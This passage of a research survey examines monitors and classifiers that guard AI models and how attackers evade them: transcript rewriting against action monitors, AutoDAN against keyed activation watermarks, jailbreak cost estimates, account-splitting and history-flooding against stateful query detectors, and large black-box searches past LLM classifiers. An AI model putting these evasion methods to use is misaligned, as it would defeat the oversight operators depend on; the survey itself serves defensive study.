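These numbers are low partly because the monitors raised alarms so readily. The intent monitor gave the maximum score of 10 to 63% of the harmless transcripts with injected instructions, so at a threshold of 5 it flagged at least that many. In the last row, the threshold for injected instructions was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so almost any suspicion triggered an alarm. Both cases are far from the refusal rates that Anthropic reports.

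The rewriter could also change only the wording, because the agent's actions were fixed in the stored transcripts. A live attacker could try to get the agent to do something less conspicuous. Pramod and colleagues point to work in which the agent was the adversary and chose its own actions. In one such study, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate failed to catch 20 of 40 attacks in any of ten trials. The benchmark therefore supports only the conclusion that rewording alone rarely hides an action from a monitor that judges actions.

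When the researchers let the rewriter change whole transcripts freely, 30% to 60% of the results were no longer harmful. Some of these failures may be due to the rewriter's limited ability, since it was a mid-sized open model.

### A monitor with a secret key

Many services use publicly available classifiers, so attackers can test thousands of prompts on their own copies and submit only those that pass. The service never receives the failed attempts. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by making each monitor depend on a secret key.

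The key determines a random direction w in the space of the model's internal values h. The provider fine-tunes the model so that h points towards w when an answer breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's word choices close to those of the original. For each token, the monitor then calculates

h · w / (|h| |w|)

It averages this over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the result exceeds a threshold. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so an answer that avoids one key's direction should be no more likely than other answers to avoid another key's.

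Aremu and colleagues tested four monitors of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each monitor missed when the attacker used AutoDAN, which searches for fluent jailbreaks. In the adapted version, the attacker also practised against a substitute monitor. For the watermark, the substitute had a different key.

| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | Adapted AutoDAN |
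|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a public text classifier | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, a public text classifier | 88 | 79 |
| Probe of internal values, without a key | 75 | 93 |
| Watermark with a secret key | 68 | 37 |

The paper emphasises the right-hand column, where the watermark missed less than half as many answers as any other monitor. But an attacker can choose the better method, and ordinary AutoDAN worked better against the watermark, at 68%. By that measure, the watermark's advantage over the other monitors shrinks to 20 to 25 points. The secret key explains why practice did not help the attacker, but not why practice made the attack so much worse.

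The comparison also understates the value of a key in one respect. For the two public classifiers, the attacker practised on a smaller relative of Qwen3Guard. An attacker with an exact copy of the target classifier and the same settings could keep only the prompts and answers that passed, and the evasion rate would approach 100%.

Practising against several keys did not help either. Aremu and colleagues required each attack to get past four monitors with different keys, and only 16 of 1,000 did. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also got past a fifth monitor, almost the same rate as after practising on one key. With only 16 attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

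The fine-tuning slightly lowered the model's scores on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and left the seventh practically unchanged. A more serious limitation is that the attackers in these tests never learned what the real monitor had decided. If a service blocks every answer that the monitor flags, each block gives an attacker information about the key. The tests support using the watermark to flag conversations for later review, although the attacker will already have the answer by then.

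### Making attacks too expensive

All these monitors miss some attacks, and Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that this is unavoidable. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he has published a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get past them. He concludes that defenders should keep searching for such prompts and fixing the weaknesses they find until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

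The proof supports only the first part of this argument, that some prompt breaks the guardrail. It gives no method for finding that prompt and doesn't show how long the search would take. The result presumably applies only to systems that answer some requests, because no prompt can break a finite guardrail that refuses every request.

Measurements are needed to tell whether defenders can make attacks expensive enough. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the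 cost for those models above $14,200.

Safeguards can evidently raise the price of this kind of search more than a hundredfold, but a different search may still succeed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

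A criminal group could afford $14,200, and a state could afford far more. Attackers who can't afford to break a well-protected model can turn to a weaker one, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach. The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. At $100 an hour, finding it cost about $174,000 if the whole group's time is counted, or $3,000 if only the successful attacker's is.

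A jailbreak can also become much easier for everyone else to use once somebody shares it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed ratings that account for this. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the ratings cover jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3.

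| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A beginner can use it, and it runs largely by itself |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

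Capability gain carries the most weight, because a jailbreak that adds no new capability does defenders little harm. Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK, that scale also scored how easily others could discover a jailbreak and turn it into a practical attack.

The ratings treat an attacker's effort as part of the risk, as Vassilev does, but they cannot show whether his goal is achievable. A score from 0 to 3 does not measure how many dollars or hours an attack takes, and it applies only to jailbreaks someone has already found. A jailbreak that took a laboratory months to discover could go from 0 to 3 for ease of discovery on the day someone posts it online. None of the four scores depends on how natural the jailbreak looks. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

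## Catching the attacker during the search

An attacker who can see only a system's answers usually has to submit many inputs before one works. The successful input may look natural, but the series of attempts leading up to it often does not. Because the service receives every attempt, a monitor that stores past queries can detect an attack in progress, even if each query would pass on its own.

### Why a black-box search repeats itself

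An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes to a picture will help most, but one with black-box access has to find them by trial and error. A program submits slightly different versions of one picture, records the label each gets, and uses the labels to choose the next versions. A single label carries little information, so the search takes many queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and that later ones reduced this by a factor of ten to a thousand.

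The versions an attacker submits are similar because the attacker wants to learn how small changes to the picture affect the model's answer, and because the final picture has to resemble the original. Ordinary users rarely submit hundreds of near-copies of one picture.

### A separate memory for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a monitor based on this difference. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, with similar numbers for pictures that look alike, and the monitor stores these for each account. When a new picture arrives, the monitor calculates its average distance to the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The paper sets the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone submitted them in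 random order. The service closes an account after an alarm, so the number of alarms equals the number of accounts an attacker uses up.

Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 alarms in about 14,700 queries and the other 6,377 alarms in about 325,000. Both averaged one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate because the monitor needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison.

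Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own monitor by disguising each query, for example by changing the picture's brightness. Their best disguise came from a neural network trained to alter pictures as much as possible without changing their labels. With this disguise, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms, about one every 140 queries. Another attack, which used the service's answers to train a local model, set off 82 alarms but succeeded only 14% of the time.

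An attacker who somehow knew when an alarm was coming could avoid it by first filling the monitor's history with unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues calculated that this would raise the cost of one adversarial picture from $20 without the monitor to about $1,500. They assumed that the monitor kept the last 10,000 queries and that the service charged $1.50 per 1,000, as Google's image service did then.

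### One memory for all accounts

Such a monitor offers little protection if attackers can easily get new accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who opened a new account after each ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries, enough to finish the attack. An attacker who guessed that the monitor needs about 50 queries to detect an attack could switch accounts after every 30 and never set off an alarm. Comparing each picture with those from every account would solve this, but with a million stored pictures, the 2019 monitor would have taken about 12 seconds per query.

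Li and colleagues' system, Blacklight, makes the comparison much faster. It rounds the pixel values, calculates a short code from each of many overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint. Near-copies share most of their codes. Blacklight rejects a picture if it shares more than 25 codes with any earlier one, whoever sent it. Checking a small picture took 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million fingerprints stored.

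Blacklight detected all eight attacks tested on four image collections. It caught seven after an average of two to eight queries, and the slowest-moving one after 18 to 42. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. A version for text detected TextFooler and two other attacks on text classifiers after two queries, and it wrongly flagged 0.49% of harmless queries.

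On a million pictures from ImageNet, the false-positive rate was 0.37%. On video frames, which resemble one another, it was 1.74%. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's content moderation handles about 300 million images a day. At that volume, a rate of 0.37% would mean about 1.1 million wrong rejections a day, and the rate might rise because each new picture would be compared with more stored ones. But each error would reject only one picture and wouldn't close the user's account.

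Blacklight has to clear its memory periodically, perhaps once a day, so an attacker could stop at every rejection and resume after the next reset. In an earlier version of the Blacklight paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the fastest attack would take about three years that way.

### Later attacks on query monitors

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues confirmed that simple disguises did not work against Blacklight. They then designed attacks that adapted to a monitor's rejections and bans. These attacks raised the success rate against four monitors, including Blacklight and the one from 2019, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The success rate stayed high when the researchers changed the monitors to resist the attacks.

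If a monitor reacts immediately, the attacker can tell which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying bans to hide this, although this means answering some extra attack queries. Blacklight can't delay its rejections in the same way, because it protects the model by withholding answers.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing a query with only one earlier query at a time. Two harmless pictures may happen to be similar, while an attacker can keep every pair of queries just different enough to pass, even though the series as a whole may still look unusual. It is uncertain how much a monitor could gain by examining the whole series, since *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* notes that little is known about the formal limits of the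 trade-off between detection and false alarms.

### How weak evidence accumulates

A simpler calculation shows how much a history can add. Let P be the distribution of ordinary queries and Q that of attack queries. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible queries x. It is the average, over attack queries, of the logarithm of how much more probable the query is under Q than under P. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the queries are independent, n of them have a total divergence of n × D.

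Pinsker's inequality connects this to the total variation distance, which limits the detection rate minus the false-positive rate:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(Q‖P) / 2 )

Suppose each query has a divergence of 0.02. For one query, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. For 50 independent queries, the total divergence is 1, and the limit is √0.5, or about 0.7.

Even the best possible monitor may fall short of these upper limits. For example, suppose the monitor receives one score per query, the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, and attacks shift the curve by 0.2 standard deviations. The divergence is then exactly 0.02, and the best monitor adds up the scores.

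| Independent queries | Pinsker limit | Best achievable difference | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 500 | No useful limit (above 1) | 0.97 | 92% |

To reach the difference of 0.52, a monitor has to wrongly flag 24% of ordinary histories. At a realistic false-positive rate, 50 queries are far too few to detect the attacker in this example, but several hundred are enough.

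Real attack queries depend on one another, which can make detection much faster. Suppose half of an attacker's queries are near-copies of earlier ones, compared with one in 1,000 ordinary queries. Checking whether a single query is a near-copy then gives a divergence of about 2.8, as much as 140 queries gave in the previous example. This is why Blacklight needed only a few queries to detect most attacks. An adaptive attacker can remove the monitor's strongest evidence by spacing queries further apart, so the monitor has to rely on weaker signs.

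### What a flagged query costs

Researchers used to measure black-box attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure when the target is a filter for malware or forbidden pictures. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but one that the filter flags may get the account suspended. They therefore calculate

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

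where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of one that the filter flags. Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on ImageNet, the filter would have flagged 50% to 84% of their queries.

The researchers changed several attacks to use more unflagged queries in place of flagged ones. The changes reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the number of extra unflagged queries needed varied enormously between attacks.

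A modified version of one attack, RayS, needed 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The original took a median of 328 queries on ImageNet, 244 of them flagged. At those ratios, the modified version would need roughly 100 to 115 flagged queries and 175 to 285 unflagged ones, so the total would be similar. It also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

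The new version of another attack, HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and increased unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. The original needed about 800 unflagged queries, so the new version would need roughly 280,000 to 1.1 million. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

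Even then, making more queries to draw fewer flags helps only against a service that counts flags. The additional queries are still variations on one picture, so a monitor like Blacklight would have more near-copies to find. An operator who uses both kinds of monitor makes it harder for an attacker to reduce either flags or queries by accepting more of the other.

### Large searches against language models

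In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic, for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and by OpenAI, for about $210 and 800,000 queries. The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), says the resulting inputs appear random. A perplexity filter would presumably flag such text, but a classifier that judges content may let it through even though it looks unnatural.

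The dollar figures leave out most of the effort. UK AISI says that development took months and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. The figures also leave out the risk of being banned. Davies and colleagues tested OpenAI's classifier with accounts exempt from bans, and they say repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. UK AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, and says both companies have since added protections against this attack.

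The volume alone would stand out on a personal account. Someone who sends 100 messages a day would need 18 years to send 660,000. But a company that uses a model to sort customer emails could easily send that many in a month, each with nearly the same instructions. For such customers, neither volume nor similarity is good evidence of an attack.

Flags are better evidence because ordinary accounts rarely get them. Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about one query in 2,000. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary account would have about a one in six billion chance of getting ten or more in 1,000 queries. An attacker with only 5% of queries flagged would get about 50. In practice, false alarms would cluster on certain users, such as toxicologists or people who test safety filters for a living, so an operator would need to review heavily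 flagged accounts before banning them.

Bans could also make the search much more expensive. Suppose the classifier flags a tenth of the 660,000 queries, the service closes an account after 50 flags, and a new account costs $5. The attacker would use up 1,320 accounts and pay $6,600 for them, 20 times the price of the queries. At ten cents each, the accounts would cost only $132.

### Several accounts and practice on a local model

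Spreading a search over many accounts weakens the evidence in each one. If an attacker splits the 50 queries in the earlier calculation among ten accounts, each account's history has a total divergence of 0.1, and the Pinsker limit falls from about 0.7 to 0.22. An operator can recover some of the evidence by linking accounts that share a payment card or network address, or by comparing queries across all accounts, as Blacklight does. Requiring a card or phone number also makes each new account more expensive, although honest users must provide one too.

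Catching the search after it has found a jailbreak may not be enough. Both jailbreaks that UK AISI found also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used, so an attacker could lose every account and still use the jailbreak from a new one. However, an operator who discovers the search in its logs may also find the jailbreak there, and can then block it or train the classifier on it.

An attacker who first practises on a similar local model, as *AdvQDet* (2024) describes, might send the service only one query, leaving it no earlier queries to compare with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot, by definition, detect such attacks.

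The researchers tested how often adversarial pictures made to fool one CIFAR-10 classifier also fooled another with a different design but the same training data. When the pictures targeted a particular wrong label, the second classifier gave that label 18.8% of the time. Training the second classifier on adversarial pictures from other models reduced this to 1.0%, but raised its error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

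An attacker who will accept any error can use the test set attack, submitting ordinary pictures until one is misclassified. Chen and colleagues point out that this would take about 13 tries against their classifier, which was 92% accurate. The pictures could be unrelated to one another, so a monitor that looks for near-copies would have nothing to flag.
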